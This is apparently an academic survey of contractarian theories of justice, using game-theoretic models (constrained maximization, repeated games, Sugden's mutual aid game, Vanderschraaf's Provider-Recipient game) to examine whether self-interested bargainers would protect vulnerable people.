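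Rawls did not claim to derive impartiality from self-interest either. Moehler describes the original position, the imagined choice behind the veil, as a device for working out what people who are already "reasonable" should accept. Such people respect one another for reasons unrelated to anyone's power to retaliate. The parties behind the veil may think only of themselves, but putting them there reflects a commitment to fairness.

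A contractarian can still use the uncertainty people really have. Someone who doesn't know whether he will fall ill needs no moral reason to buy insurance, and Kavka's argument can begin from that fact. A problem arises when a theorist asks people to ignore what they do know.

In *The Prince and the Pauper*, Leong tested thicker and thinner veils of ignorance. Participants preferred an equal split when they knew little about their social position and the status quo when they knew more. Once they knew their position, those in stronger positions were especially likely to call a reversal of fortunes unfair.

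Strong's reasons to accept a veil depend on how much it would lose by doing so. Behind the veil, with an equal chance of being either party, it would vote for both restraint and aid. If Weak can attack, that vote leaves the real Strong with 5.8, only 0.2 less than restraint alone. If Weak is harmless, the same vote leaves Strong 4.2 worse off than no agreement. A Strong that knows this has no self-interested reason to go behind the veil. Even a Strong that accepted a long-term aid rule while its future was uncertain will want to leave once it learns that it has stayed strong, unless the others can impose a heavy penalty for leaving.

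## Repeated dealings, punishment and the will to comply

A party that has accepted a duty of aid still takes a loss each time it helps. Strong loses 2 whenever it helps Weak, so at that moment it would do better not to help. Gauthier thought the right kind of disposition gives an agent a reason to help anyway. Game theorists look instead at how other people will treat the agent afterwards.

### Constrained maximization

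Gauthier compared *straightforward maximizers*, who do whatever benefits them most at the time, even if that means breaking an agreement, with *constrained maximizers*, who keep fair agreements with people they expect to do the same. Constrained maximizers act like straightforward ones toward everyone else. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer, because people who can tell the difference will make agreements only with those who keep them.

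The outcome depends on how well they can read each other's dispositions. In the earlier example of the two farmers, each gets 5 sacks if neither raids and 3 if both do, while a farmer who raids a peaceful neighbor gets 6 and leaves him 1. If everyone could read dispositions perfectly, two constrained maximizers would always get 5 each, and a straightforward maximizer would never get more than 3. If nobody could read them at all, cheats would prosper. Gauthier thought real people were "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

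Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognize each other, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one. Where recognition fails in any other way, both farmers raid. A constrained maximizer then expects 3 + 2*rp* − 2(1 − *r*)*q* sacks and a straightforward one expects 3 + 3*rq*, so the constrained maximizer does better if

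*p*/*q* > 3/2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, *p* must be more than 2.5 times *q*. If only one farmer in ten is, it must be more than 10.5 times *q*. Constrained maximization therefore pays best where it is already common, and the first people to adopt it among cheats will probably lose by it. Cheats also have every reason to learn to look honest, which raises *q*. (Computer tests of constrained maximizers come up later, with AI agents.)

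Even where constrained maximization is in an agent's interest, it adds no duties beyond those the parties agreed to. If Strong is a constrained maximizer and has accepted the package of restraint and aid, it will help Weak without looking for a way out, even though helping lowers its own payoff by 2. But if Weak is harmless and has nothing to sell, Strong has no agreement with it to keep.

Gauthier also needed to show that a disposition worth acquiring is worth acting on when the time comes. Even if we grant him this for dispositions people really acquired and promises they really made, his principles come from a bargain that never took place. A farmer might have sworn to burn down his barn next winter if a stranger had offered him a fortune for the oath. No stranger came, so when winter arrives he has no reason to burn it. People would have made countless agreements in one situation or another,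 and a self-interested agent needs a reason to comply with this one.

In 2013 Gauthier replied to an objection of this kind. He argued that since nobody can hold the bargaining session, following the principles it would produce brings society as close as possible to being a voluntary association. That is a good reason for people who want to live in a voluntary association, but Gauthier meant to persuade agents whatever they wanted, and many could want something else. The objection applies to restraint as well as aid, though a farmer who ignores a hypothetical ban on raiding will usually have to deal with an angry neighbor, while a rich man who ignores a hypothetical duty to feed the poor may face no such consequence.

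### Repeated games and the folk theorem

The threat of retaliation gives people a reason to comply that does not depend on a hypothetical agreement. Suppose the two farmers face the same choice every year, and let *d* be the weight each gives to the next year compared with this one. A farmer who cares equally about both years but sees a 10 percent chance that his neighbor will move away has a *d* of 0.9. Each farmer leaves the other's harvest alone until one of them raids, and after that both raid every year.

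A farmer who breaks the peace gains 1 sack this year, 6 instead of 5, and loses 2 in every later year, 3 instead of 5. Receiving 1 in every later year is worth *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*) today. So he keeps the peace if

1 ≤ 2 × *d*/(1 − *d*),

which holds when *d* is at least 1/3. If both farmers follow the rule and *d* is that high, neither gains by changing his behavior alone. Game theorists call such a combination of strategies an equilibrium.

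The *folk theorem* generalizes this result. It covers every set of average payoffs that the players could reach together and that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on him. If the players care enough about the future, then under fairly mild conditions each such set is the average outcome of some equilibrium. A farmer who always raids gets at least 3 sacks whatever his neighbor does, so the theorem covers every reachable pair of averages in which both farmers get more than 3.

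Peace is one of these, but so is an arrangement in which the first farmer raids in two years out of every five and the second never raids back. The first then averages 5.4 sacks and the second 3.4. The second farmer puts up with this because resisting would start a feud that leaves him with 3. Repetition can therefore give people a reason to keep almost any rule, including one that lets some of them plunder others.

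Such predictions also often depend on all the players knowing the exact value of *d*. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) calls this a strong assumption and studies strategies that remain optimal for all high values of *d*. The farmers' peace passes this test, since it holds for every *d* above 1/3. But the lopsided arrangement also passes, with a higher threshold, so the test does not select the fairer rule.

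Strong and Weak can also deal with each other repeatedly, returning to mutual attack after any breach. Under restraint alone, Strong gains 4 by attacking once and then loses 6 in every later round, so it complies if *d* is at least 0.4. Under the package of restraint and aid, Strong gains most by cheating when Weak needs help. It then saves 2 by refusing aid, gains 4 by attacking at the same time, and loses 5.8 in every later round, so it complies only if *d* is at least about 0.51. Self-interest can support both duties, but in this example adding aid requires more patience.

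The penalty for refusing aid has to be the loss of peace. If Weak merely stopped helping Strong and released Strong from its duty to help, Strong would be 0.2 better off. The threat of a return to war would give Strong a reason to comply, but Weak would lose almost 32 a round if war resumed, and both parties would be tempted to forgive the breach and start again. If Strong expects forgiveness, the threat gives it much less reason to comply.

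If Weak is harmless, repeated dealings between the two don't protect it. Strong gets 4 a round by attacking, whatever Weak does, so no value of *d* gives Strong a reason to stop. Any protection for Weak has to come from someone else whose cooperation Strong wants.

### Sugden's mutual aid game

Before Britain had a welfare state, workers in some communities took up a collection when one of them was too sick or injured to work. The economist Robert Sugden modelled this practice in the 1980s. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, describes the model as a generalization of Hume's example of two farmers who need each other's help with the harvest.

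In each round, one of *n* workers falls sick at random, and each of the others decides whether to give. A gift lowers the giver's payoff by *c* and raises the sick worker's by *b*, where *b* is much larger than *c*. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability *d*.

The simplest penalty is permanent exclusion: a worker who refuses to give once will never receive help again. A worker who always gives has a 1/*n* chance of being sick, in which case he receives (*n* − 1)*b*. In all other rounds he pays *c*. His average gain per round is therefore

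(1/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*b* − ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *c* = (*n* − 1)(*b* − *c*)/*n*.

If he refuses, he saves *c* now and loses this average gain in every later round. Giving pays if

*c* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × (*n* − 1)(*b* − *c*)/*n*.

With five workers, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, each worker gains an average of 1.6 a round. If *d* is at least about 0.385, each has a selfish reason to give, and so to fulfill a positive duty. Nobody has to threaten violence, because it is enough for the others to stop helping anyone who does not help.

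Sugden's own penalty is milder. Every worker starts in good standing, and the others contribute to a sick worker only if he is in good standing. A worker loses his good standing by failing to make a required contribution and regains it as soon as he makes one. If he falls sick in the meantime, the others contribute nothing to him.

To find the threshold, let *D* be the value of starting a round in good standing instead of bad. With probability 1/*n* the worker falls sick. Good standing then brings him (*n* − 1)*b*, and he keeps the advantage *D* into the next round. If he stays well, he contributes and ends the round in good standing either way. So *D* = (1/*n*)[(*n* − 1)*b* + *dD*], which gives *D* = (*n* − 1)*b*/(*n* − *d*). He contributes if *c* ≤ *dD*, or

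*d* ≥ *nc*/((*n* − 1)*b* + *c*).

For the five workers this is 5/13, or 0.385, the same threshold as before, and the two formulas agree for any *n*, *b* and *c*. They agree because a healthy worker faces the same choice in each round, whether to give up *c* now for good standing in the next. If he gains by refusing once, he gains by always refusing, and a worker who always refuses gets no help under either penalty.

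Sugden's rule and permanent exclusion deter deliberate refusal at exactly the same values of *d*, but Sugden's rule penalises mistakes less. With *d* at 0.9, a worker who forgets to give once loses about 2.6 in expected help under Sugden's rule and 14.4 under permanent exclusion. Since people do forget and misjudge one another, Sugden's rule seems much better for real workers to adopt.

The game assumes that everyone is equally likely to fall sick. Suppose instead that one of the five workers has a probability *s* of being the sick one. He receives 12 in the rounds when he is sick and pays 1 in the others, so he averages 13*s* − 1. If *s* is below 1/13 (about 7.7 percent), he loses by belonging to the scheme and won't stay in it, however patient he is. This is the same limit of aid as insurance that arose earlier, and Strong would lose by joining.

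### Members who can never give

Sugden also considers a group in which a few members can fall sick like the others but can never contribute. Under the rule, they are always in good standing. An able worker who refuses to help one of them loses his good standing, so the other able workers will not help him when he falls sick. The table shows this rule applied to the five workers, with permanent exclusion as the penalty, and compares it with a rule under which able workers help only one another.

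| Members who can never give | Able worker's gain per round, everyone covered | Lowest *d* | Able worker's gain per round, only able workers covered | Lowest *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.385 | 1.6 | 0.385 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.714 | 0.8 | 0.556 |
| 3 | −0.2 | None | 0.4 | 0.714 |

Self-interested workers can keep a rule that protects members who can neither help nor harm them, if the group has only one or two such members. The other able workers provide the protection that a harmless Weak lacked. But with three such members, an able worker gives more than he gets back, and the rule collapses. However few there are, each able worker would gain more if the rule left them out.

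### Vanderschraaf's Provider-Recipient game

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf uses a related game to defend the view that justice consists of rules for mutual advantage. Critics object that, on this view, society owes nothing to people who cannot contribute. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, replies that these critics assume a "Contribution Requirement", under which society owes a share of the benefits only to those who can and do help create them. He thinks a theory of mutual advantage does not need this requirement.

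His game, as Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable*, sets it out, continues indefinitely. In each round:

1. Members meet in pairs, with a new partner each time. Chance decides who is a provider, who is an active recipient and who is an inactive recipient.
2. The provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer.
3. An active recipient can accept the offer or reject it. Rejection destroys the whole good, so the provider gets nothing either.
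4. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider keeps as much as he likes.

Past conduct determines how members treat each other. A member is guilty if, as a provider, he has ever offered an innocent partner less than half, and innocent otherwise. Providers offer half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one, however generous. So if a provider cheats an inactive partner, other members punish him later.

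For this to be an equilibrium, keeping the whole good once must gain a provider no more than guilt will cost him. If *u*(1) is the value of the whole good, *u*(½) the value of half, *V* what an innocent member expects per round and *G* what a guilty one expects, the condition is

*u*(1) − *u*(½) ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × (*V* − *G*).

Suppose, for simplicity, that each member is a provider half the time, that a recipient is inactive with probability *i*, and that value is proportional to the size of the share. An innocent member gets half the good in every round, so *V* = ½. A guilty member gets nothing as a recipient or when he provides for an active recipient. Inactive recipients cannot destroy the good and depend on active people to punish those who cheat them, so a guilty provider keeps all of it when he meets one, and *G* = *i*/2. The condition becomes *d* ≥ 1/(2 − *i*). The minimum *d* is 0.5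 if every recipient is active and about 0.67 if half are inactive, and it approaches 1 as *i* approaches 1.

The punishers need a motive too. On Eriksson's description, members become guilty only by offering too little, so an active recipient who accepts a generous offer from a guilty provider gains and suffers no penalty. If recipients accept, a guilty provider can escape punishment by giving up a small share of the good, and in the simplified version he then loses almost nothing by being guilty. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat accepting such offers as an offense as well.

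Eriksson reports that all players are better off when they share with everyone than when they share only with active recipients. They gain from universal sharing if the first half of the good is worth more to them than the second, as the first half of a meal is to a hungry person. If value were proportional to the size of the share, they would have no reason to prefer either rule, because each player would lose as much by giving to inactive partners as they gained when inactive themselves.

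Vanderschraaf also considers an unlucky member who meets only inactive recipients whenever he provides. Even this member does better under universal sharing than under the narrower rule if he is inactive more than 29.29 percent of the time. That figure is consistent with valuing a share of the good at its square root. Under universal sharing he gets half the good in every round, which is then worth about 0.707. Under the narrower rule he gets 1 when he provides and nothing when he is inactive, so he averages less than 0.707 if he provides less than 70.7 percent of the time.

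### When the others know who will never contribute

In this argument, a member shares with inactive people because he will be inactive himself. Eriksson accepts the argument for children and for people who are temporarily ill or hurt. But once members can identify those who will always be inactive, they do better to exclude them, because the same amount is then divided among fewer people. In the mutual aid table, an able worker gains 1.2 a round instead of 1.0 by leaving out the one member who can never give. If nobody could tell who was permanently inactive, members would have to choose between sharing with everybody and sharing with nobody, but Eriksson thinks that in reality it is usually easy to tell.

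Adding punishments does not answer Eriksson's objection. With the right punishments, self-interested people can sustain almost any behavior, so Vanderschraaf has to explain why they would choose to punish the neglect of people whose inclusion leaves them somewhat worse off. He replaces the Contribution Requirement with one that asks people to contribute only if they can. Eriksson calls this a moral assumption and points out that Vanderschraaf criticizes Gauthier for building property rights into the starting point of his bargain. Weithman (2021), in *Justice & its motives*, similarly worries that Vanderschraaf goes outside mutual advantage, as he accuses others of doing.

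One reply to the vulnerability objection is that severely disabled people contribute more than it assumes. Many do, and Eriksson notes that whether an impairment prevents someone from contributing depends partly on how a society designs its buildings and jobs. But self-interested people would pay for ramps or rehabilitation only if they got back more than they spent. Other writers count the love and care that disabled people give. Eriksson finds it implausible that a person's claim to food should depend on making a provider feel loved, and she fears that the provider could abuse that power. Others count obedience to the law as a contribution. But self-interested people would not reward someone for refraining from harm he is unable to do, and someone who cannot work needs food as well as peace. Eriksson (2024) returned to the replies to the objection and again concluded that none of them solves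 it.

She thinks Vanderschraaf's game is more promising as an explanation of why people believe in sharing. For our ancestors, the effort of tracking who was permanently disabled and who would recover may have outweighed the benefit, so a general habit of sharing could have evolved. This is plausible, but it gives a present-day egoist with access to medical records no reason to keep the habit.

A defender can make the more modest claim that self-interested people could protect the vulnerable, whether or not they would. This answers the objection that such protection is impossible, the first of those that *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes. The philosopher Jeppe von Platz thinks it misses the main point. In *The silver bullet*, von Platz (2022) argues that Vanderschraaf's game establishes that justice as mutual advantage can show concern for the vulnerable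 in some situations, but the objection is that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone, vulnerable or not, in all relevant situations. An equilibrium in which the able happen to share does not meet that demand.

### Equilibria without aid

The mutual aid game also has an equilibrium in which nobody ever gives. A worker who gave alone would lose 1 and get nothing back, so no one has a reason to start, however much weight he gives to the future. In another equilibrium, four of the workers help one another and ignore the fifth, although he is as able and willing to help as they are. Each of the four gains 1.2 a round, and the arrangement holds if *d* is at least 0.455. The four could even require the fifth to help all of them while only two of them help him. He would still gain an average of 0.4 a round, so he would comply if *d* were at least about 0.71.

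Vanderschraaf tries to narrow the range of possible agreements with a condition he calls Baseline Consistency. It allows only agreements that the parties would not have to renegotiate if the cooperative surplus changed in size. Eriksson notes that equal sharing meets this condition but so do other arrangements, and she asks whether he would call those just too. Vanderschraaf himself worries that his theory may include too much. He argues that without the Contribution Requirement, rules of mutual advantage might also require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures.

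Bargaining can rule out an equilibrium when everyone prefers another. Five able workers would choose mutual aid, worth 1.6 a round to each, over no aid. If one of the five can never give aid, the other four would each prefer to leave that person out, and can do so without that person's consent.

But if the group already covers everyone, perhaps out of habit or kindness, no able worker can gain by refusing alone, since the others would stop helping him. To get the extra 0.2 a round, the able workers would have to change the rule together. Self-interest can thus sustain a duty of aid that self-interested people would not have chosen, at least until enough of them agree to drop it. A small group could agree easily, but a large society might need a political campaign, which gives an established welfare system some protection even from people who lose by it.

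### Aid as a duty of humanity

Sugden agrees with Eriksson that the able gain nothing from including people who can never contribute. He imagines mutual aid beginning with pairs, like Hume's two farmers, and points out that nobody who could give help would make such a pact with someone who could not. Unlike Eriksson, he sees no serious problem here for a theory like Hume's. Hume used "justice" for the rules about keeping possessions, transferring them by consent and honouring promises. Hume thought the rich also have a moral obligation to help people in need, but he derived it from humanity, our natural sympathy with people who suffer.

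Aid can be a matter of humanity and still be required. In Hume's Britain, the law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes. Sugden reads Hume as holding that the two kinds of obligation arise from different feelings but need not differ in moral force or legal status. If so, Narveson cannot conclude that aid is unenforceable just because it is not part of the bargain.

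Sugden also explains how the vulnerable might come to be included. Once workers have a rule that everyone who is not sick should contribute, they can easily come to read it as "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". They might also think it inhumane to deny people vital insurance only because they cannot pay for it. Self-interest and resentment then help to maintain the rule. People who count on others' contributions feel wronged when someone deliberately withholds one, and bystanders who follow the rule sympathize with them. "What more need one ask?" Sugden writes. In *Reply to critics*, Vanderschraaf (2021) responded by considering how his account might incorporate Hume's laws of humanity.

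Hume did not think self-interest was enough to make people follow the rules of justice either. In a small society, each person can see that his own breaches threaten the peace he depends on, but in a nation the damage is remote, and passion or temptation easily makes people overlook it. Sympathy with the victims then leads people to condemn injustice, but Hume thought large societies also need governments to enforce the rules. If he was right, restraint in a large society depends partly on sympathy and public force, just as aid to the vulnerable does.

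## Who counts as a party to the agreement

If Weak is harmless and has nothing to offer, Strong refuses both rules. Critics of contractarianism often complain that it leaves people like Weak without help, but it also leaves them without any agreed protection against robbery, enslavement or murder.

In a passage Sugden quotes from the *Enquiries*, Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would be under no "restraint of justice" toward them and they could own nothing.

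Stark explains why contractarians who derive justice from bargaining reach the same result. Like Strong when Weak is harmless, people far stronger than their neighbors have no reason to agree to common rules. On this view, the people they dominate therefore have no claim of justice against them.

Hume was uneasy about a real case, in which Europeans in the Americas, he wrote, were "tempted to imagine" that they stood in this relation to the native peoples and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. Sugden finds it hard to tell how Hume would have shown that the Europeans' conduct was unjust as well as inhumane. The example also raises the worry that, if powerless people have no claims, the strong benefit from believing that others are powerless and from making them so.

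### Gauthier's boundary

Gauthier openly accepted the exclusion, writing that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality." *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* quotes the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, who adds children and future generations to the list. On his reading, able adults living now do not need the agreement of anyone on the list to get whatever benefits they offer. A farmer, for example, can milk a cow without its agreement.

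The agreement excludes future generations, so the problem extends beyond a small minority. Even if everyone alive had equal power, they could ruin the lives of people born two centuries later, who could do nothing to them in return.

Gauthier expected readers to object that this violated their moral intuitions. He told them to trust theory instead, and asked what weight such an objection could have if morality is to be part of rational choice. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, suggests that our neglect of the poor and the severely disabled may vindicate Gauthier's honesty. But Gauthier wanted to establish what people have reason to do, and neglect is evidence only of how they behave.

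The political philosopher Brian Barry was much less forgiving. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, he describes a "seemingly inexhaustible capacity" for inventing justifications of cruelty to people and animals. He criticizes theories of mutual advantage, though he concedes that they may seem hardly worth attacking compared with the doctrine that animals are unconscious mechanisms.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum traces the exclusion of disabled people to the core ideas of the social contract tradition. Silvers and Francis (2005) report in *Justice through Trust* that she would replace the tradition's emphasis on procedure with goals for the distribution of what is good for people. Philosophers had already accused the tradition of excluding women and racial minorities, but those exclusions relied on false beliefs about what people could do, which evidence can correct. In *Disability and Contractual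 Expectations*, Beaudry (2021) follows Nussbaum in pointing out that people with severe intellectual disabilities may actually lack the capacities a contractor needs.

Gauthier could reply that Nussbaum assumes the moral standing of the people she wants to include, while he tried to start without moral assumptions. The reply is fair, but it still leaves the powerless outside the agreement. His proviso doesn't help them much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even if nobody could bring the gains of past domination to the bargain, inequalities in natural talent would make domination possible again.

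### Nothing to offer and nothing to threaten

Eriksson distinguishes two kinds of powerlessness: being unable to add to the resources that others share, and being unable to inconvenience anyone. She discusses two musicians who both need quiet to practice, so each contributes to the other's work by staying silent for part of the day. Someone who could not make noise could not contribute in this way.

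| | Can harm the others | Cannot harm the others |
|---|---|---|
| **Can produce something they want** | Restraint and a share of the gains | Protection, if willing work is worth more to the strong than what they could take by force |
| **Cannot produce anything they want** | Restraint, and perhaps aid in exchange for peace | Neither restraint nor aid |

A raider who grows nothing can still bargain by threatening to steal. Buchanan argued that productive people might have to pay thieves to respect property. A harmless worker can bargain by offering labor, though perhaps only for terms close to servitude. People who can neither produce nor threaten lack both means of getting an agreement, even a bad one.

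A threat is useful in bargaining only if the person making it can also promise to withdraw it. A wolf can kill a farmer's sheep, but it cannot promise to leave them alone, so the farmer has no reason to bargain with it. Hobbes excludes animals for this reason, which applies equally to a dangerous person who cannot understand an agreement.

On Eriksson's account, self-interested people exclude anyone who would take more out of the common stock than they put in. They would therefore exclude a woman who works all day and produces 4 but needs 5 to live, and include a neighbor with the same needs who produces 6. If a machine that costs 0.5 a day raised the woman's output to 6, the others would gain 0.5 a day by paying for it and including her. Whether she counts as a party would then depend on the machine's price, since the others would lose by including her if it cost more than 1 a day.

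According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lawrence Becker thinks such gains are common enough to bring most disabled people, and everyone who cares for them, into the agreement. For the rest he proposes social insurance that offers a dignified standard of care. But healthy bargainers are less likely to need that care and would object to paying equal premiums. Becker would also have to explain why the same argument does not apply to every kind of bad luck, because if it did, his theory would become egalitarianism.

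Beaudry considers less direct contributions by people with severe intellectual disabilities. They create jobs in care, encourage the development of medical institutions and technology that others may need one day, and teach everyone something about their own vulnerability. But self-interested people could get most of these benefits in other ways. If they value care only as a source of employment, a factory making yoga mats would do as well. Beaudry argues that anyone who thinks care is more worthwhile than yoga mats has assumed a moral reason that the bargain was supposed to produce.

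### Whether protection is impossible, uncertain or unlikely

Van Schoelandt separates three objections that critics often conflate. The strongest is that self-interested people could not possibly protect the vulnerable. A single counterexample is enough to refute this, and Vanderschraaf's Provider-Recipient game is one. Another is Sugden's group of workers, which can sustain help for a member who will never be able to give any.

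A more cautious critic objects that the strong may grant or withhold such protection, depending on the circumstances. Van Schoelandt concedes this. He thinks defenders of mutual advantage have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice. That answer is plausible if the guarantee concerns what will happen, since no theory can ensure that people will feed the sick, but it is less plausible if the guarantee concerns whose interests count. Utilitarians can't promise that any particular person will do well, but they count everyone's welfare from the start, whether or not anyone else gains by it, which contractarians who rely only on bargaining cannot do.

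The remaining objection is that protection is improbable. Van Schoelandt thinks this calls for more research into what makes inclusion more or less likely and what makes people vulnerable. His example of sleep suggests part of the answer. Everyone is helpless for several hours a night, yet societies in which people lose their claims while asleep are very rare. Sleepers wake up and can retaliate, and anyone who might attack a sleeper also has to sleep.

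Protection is therefore very likely where vulnerability is brief and universal. Eriksson's objection to Vanderschraaf still holds where vulnerability is permanent and easy to identify. Vanderschraaf's game therefore answers the charge of impossibility but not the other two objections.

Van Schoelandt notes that some critics would be dissatisfied even if the vulnerable received every benefit, because the strong might owe those benefits to one another rather than to the vulnerable. For example, if Sugden's able workers neglect a disabled member, they answer only to one another.

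### Protection through people who care

Many powerless people matter a great deal to someone with power. Christopher Morris has explored how this might bring them within a contract for mutual advantage. As Cook describes the idea, those who care about children and the severely disabled would find it reprehensible to deny them moral standing, and would refuse to cooperate with anyone who did. Even an indifferent person would then have a reason to treat the powerless well, because he would otherwise risk losing partners.

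Suppose that Weak is harmless and poor, and that Strong gains 4 by attacking it. A third party, Carer, can trade with Strong for a joint profit of 10, which they split equally by custom. If Carer refuses to trade with anyone who attacks Weak, Strong has to choose between 4 from attacking and 5 from trading, so it stops attacking. Once Weak has an ally strong enough to secure this restraint, Strong will also accept the aid rule, which lowers its payoff by only another 0.2.

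However, the boycott has to be credible. If Strong keeps attacking despite it, Carer loses her 5 and Weak still suffers. Cook points out that people in Carer's position must be strongly altruistic to accept what they lose by turning away inconsiderate partners.

Carer's position is worse if custom does not fix the terms of trade. Suppose that the figures are sums of money, that Weak's safety is worth 6 to Carer, and that Carer and Strong split every gain equally. Protection costs Strong 4, so an equal split sets its price at 5, which is Carer's entire profit from the trade.

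| | Strong's money | Carer's money | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carer's concern left out of the bargain | 9 | 5 | Attacked |
| Carer's concern included in the bargain | 10 | 0 | Safe |

This is the exploitation Susan Dimock fears when she defends Gauthier's assumption that the parties take no interest in one another. Carer has gained by her own standards, because she values Weak's safety at more than she paid for it. But Strong profits from her affection, and the more she cares, the more it can charge. The philosopher Eva Kittay adds that a contract that leaves out dependents will tend to understate their caregivers' needs.

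Leaving out concern for others, as Dimock recommends, protects Carer's money but leaves Weak unprotected. It is also open to Hubin's objection, because a real parent has little reason to comply with terms that ignore what happens to the child.

Feminist philosophers disagree about whether a contractarian can resolve this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jean Hampton thought that a feminist contract theory had to start from the intrinsic value of persons, which makes it contractualist. Ruth Sample replies that this begs the question, and that a Hobbesian theory can condemn exploitation in caring relationships without that assumption. If Sample is right, contractarians can object on behalf of Carer, who has something to bargain with, but still not on behalf of Weak.

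This kind of protection also covers only people whom somebody loves. Eriksson observes that most severely disabled children have parents who love them, but the parents will die, and not all of the children will have partners or friends to take their place. She reports that Vanderschraaf rejects the approach because it makes justice partial. If Carer's affection may enter the bargain, a theorist also needs a reason to exclude the hatred of a neighbor who would give something up to see Weak suffer. Rawls and Gauthier excluded envy and spite as irrational because these emotions make cooperation impossible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this greatly narrows the theory, since such emotions are common.

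Cohen (2016) is more optimistic, arguing in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* that contractarians can justify equal moral standing for human persons in some respects, and enough standing for many animals to require what we ordinarily call decent treatment. He accepts that some beings may have more standing than others but denies that this licenses oppression. If standing depends on human concern, we should expect such inequality, since people care more about dogs than about rats.

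The result is still a bargain among people who pursue their own ends, though they are no longer indifferent to one another. Cook calls it ad hoc to introduce moral constraints before an agreement for mutual advantage. That criticism is fair if a theorist adds concern for the weak to get the right answer, but not if he is reporting a concern that people already have. He still can't claim that the duty is owed to Weak, because Strong made its promise to Carer, who can release Strong from it whenever she likes.

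### Trustees and later stages

Rawls's theory faces a version of the same problem. He grounded claims to justice in people's capacity for morality, but he also adopted Hume's idea that justice arises only among people of roughly equal ability. Stark argues that Rawls's theory doesn't need the second idea. A very talented person refuses to cooperate on equal terms only if he knows how talented he is, and the veil of ignorance hides this from the parties.

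In his later work, Rawls assumed instead that all citizens can cooperate fully throughout their lives. Critics took this to mean that people who cannot do so have weaker claims. Stark thinks the assumption only separates two questions. The first is how people who produce things together should divide them, which is a matter of reciprocity. The second is what people who cannot cooperate should receive, since they are owed justice simply as persons. In Cook's account of this approach, the parties first choose principles of distribution and establish a social minimum later, when they settle constitutional questions.

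Cook objects that this gives the excluded an inferior position. They receive support because they are needy, and they have no claim under the difference principle, which governs shares among those who cooperate. He thinks the arrangement also expresses the attitude that they are inferior. Whether he is right that their position is financially inferior depends on how high the minimum is. Someone who needs constant nursing may well need more than an equal share, and a separate principle could provide it.

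In Nicholas Southwood's version of contractualism, moral rules are those that perfect deliberators would agree on, and trustees represent anyone the rules affect who cannot deliberate. A trustee can therefore reject a principle from the standpoint of someone with a severide disability. Cook objects that this considers the interests of those they represent without showing them the respect owed to equals. Southwood sees it as an advantage that the theory includes their interests without treating them as full parties to the agreement.

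These proposals protect the powerless well, but only because Rawls and Southwood do not make anyone's standing depend on bargaining power. A trustee sent into a contractarian bargain would have no more to offer than the person he represented, so Strong could ignore him. A veto could help him, as it helped the third person who added nothing, whose share rose from 0 to 3.33. But the two producers would have to grant him that veto, and each would lose about 1.67 if they did.

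### Trust and shared goals

Silvers and Francis think it is a mistake to picture a social contract as a bargain at all. They point out that the rule that each party to a contract must receive something in exchange became central to the law only in the nineteenth century. On the older view, people could bind themselves for reasons that concerned others. They see social contracting as a project of building trust, in which people who cannot bargain can still take part.

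They also object to treating justice as mainly a matter of dividing goods. Two wheelchair users sued the state of Tennessee because they couldn't get into its courtrooms. One of them had been jailed after he failed to crawl back up the stairs following a recess, while county officials stood by laughing. Without access to a court, a person can't enforce even other people's duty not to interfere.

Trust benefits everyone because people who trust one another spend less on enforcing agreements. Silvers and Francis argue that we learn whom to trust partly by watching how people treat those who cannot reward or punish them. This suggests a self-interested reason to treat such people well, which the two farmers can illustrate. A farmer who means to raid his trusting neighbor once and then move away gains 3 sacks by winning her trust (6 instead of 3). One who means to stay gains 2 sacks a year (5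 instead of 3), worth 20 in total if *d* is 0.9. Suppose that each can win his neighbor's trust by sparing a helpless third person whom he could have robbed of 4 sacks. The farmer who means to stay will do so, but the one who means to leave will not, because he would give up 4 sacks to gain 3.

Under these conditions, self-interest leads people to protect someone who has no power. But the farmer could prove the same thing by burning four sacks of his own grain. The helpless person is safe only while people treat decency toward the helpless as the test of a good neighbor, and they have no self-interested reason to prefer that test. If protecting that person took more than 20 sacks, even the farmer who stayed would refuse.

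Other critics doubt that disabled people's own trust adds much. Eriksson points out that people without disabilities can be trusting too, and that disabled people, like everyone else, vary in how much goodwill they show. Beaudry considers Silvers and Francis's argument the best contractarian case for including people with severe intellectual disabilities, but thinks it relies on two meanings of "trust." We may "trust" that someone will take a purse left on a busy metro platform, meaning only that we predict it. Cooperation among strangers might need little more than reliable predictions, whereas people with severe intellectual disabilities give and receive a more personal kind of trust. Silvers and Francis have to show that this personal trust produces the kind that large societies need.

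Cook offers another way to lower the requirements for taking part. Two people who share an intention to paint a house must each know what the other intends, which young children and many people with cognitive disabilities cannot do. But an adult and a small child can share the goal of putting away toys. They pick up different toys, keep out of each other's way and take turns at the box. Each comes to rely on the other, and Cook argues that this reliance can create duties to do one's part and to prevent losses to the other. The adult should also be slower to blame the child when things go wrong.

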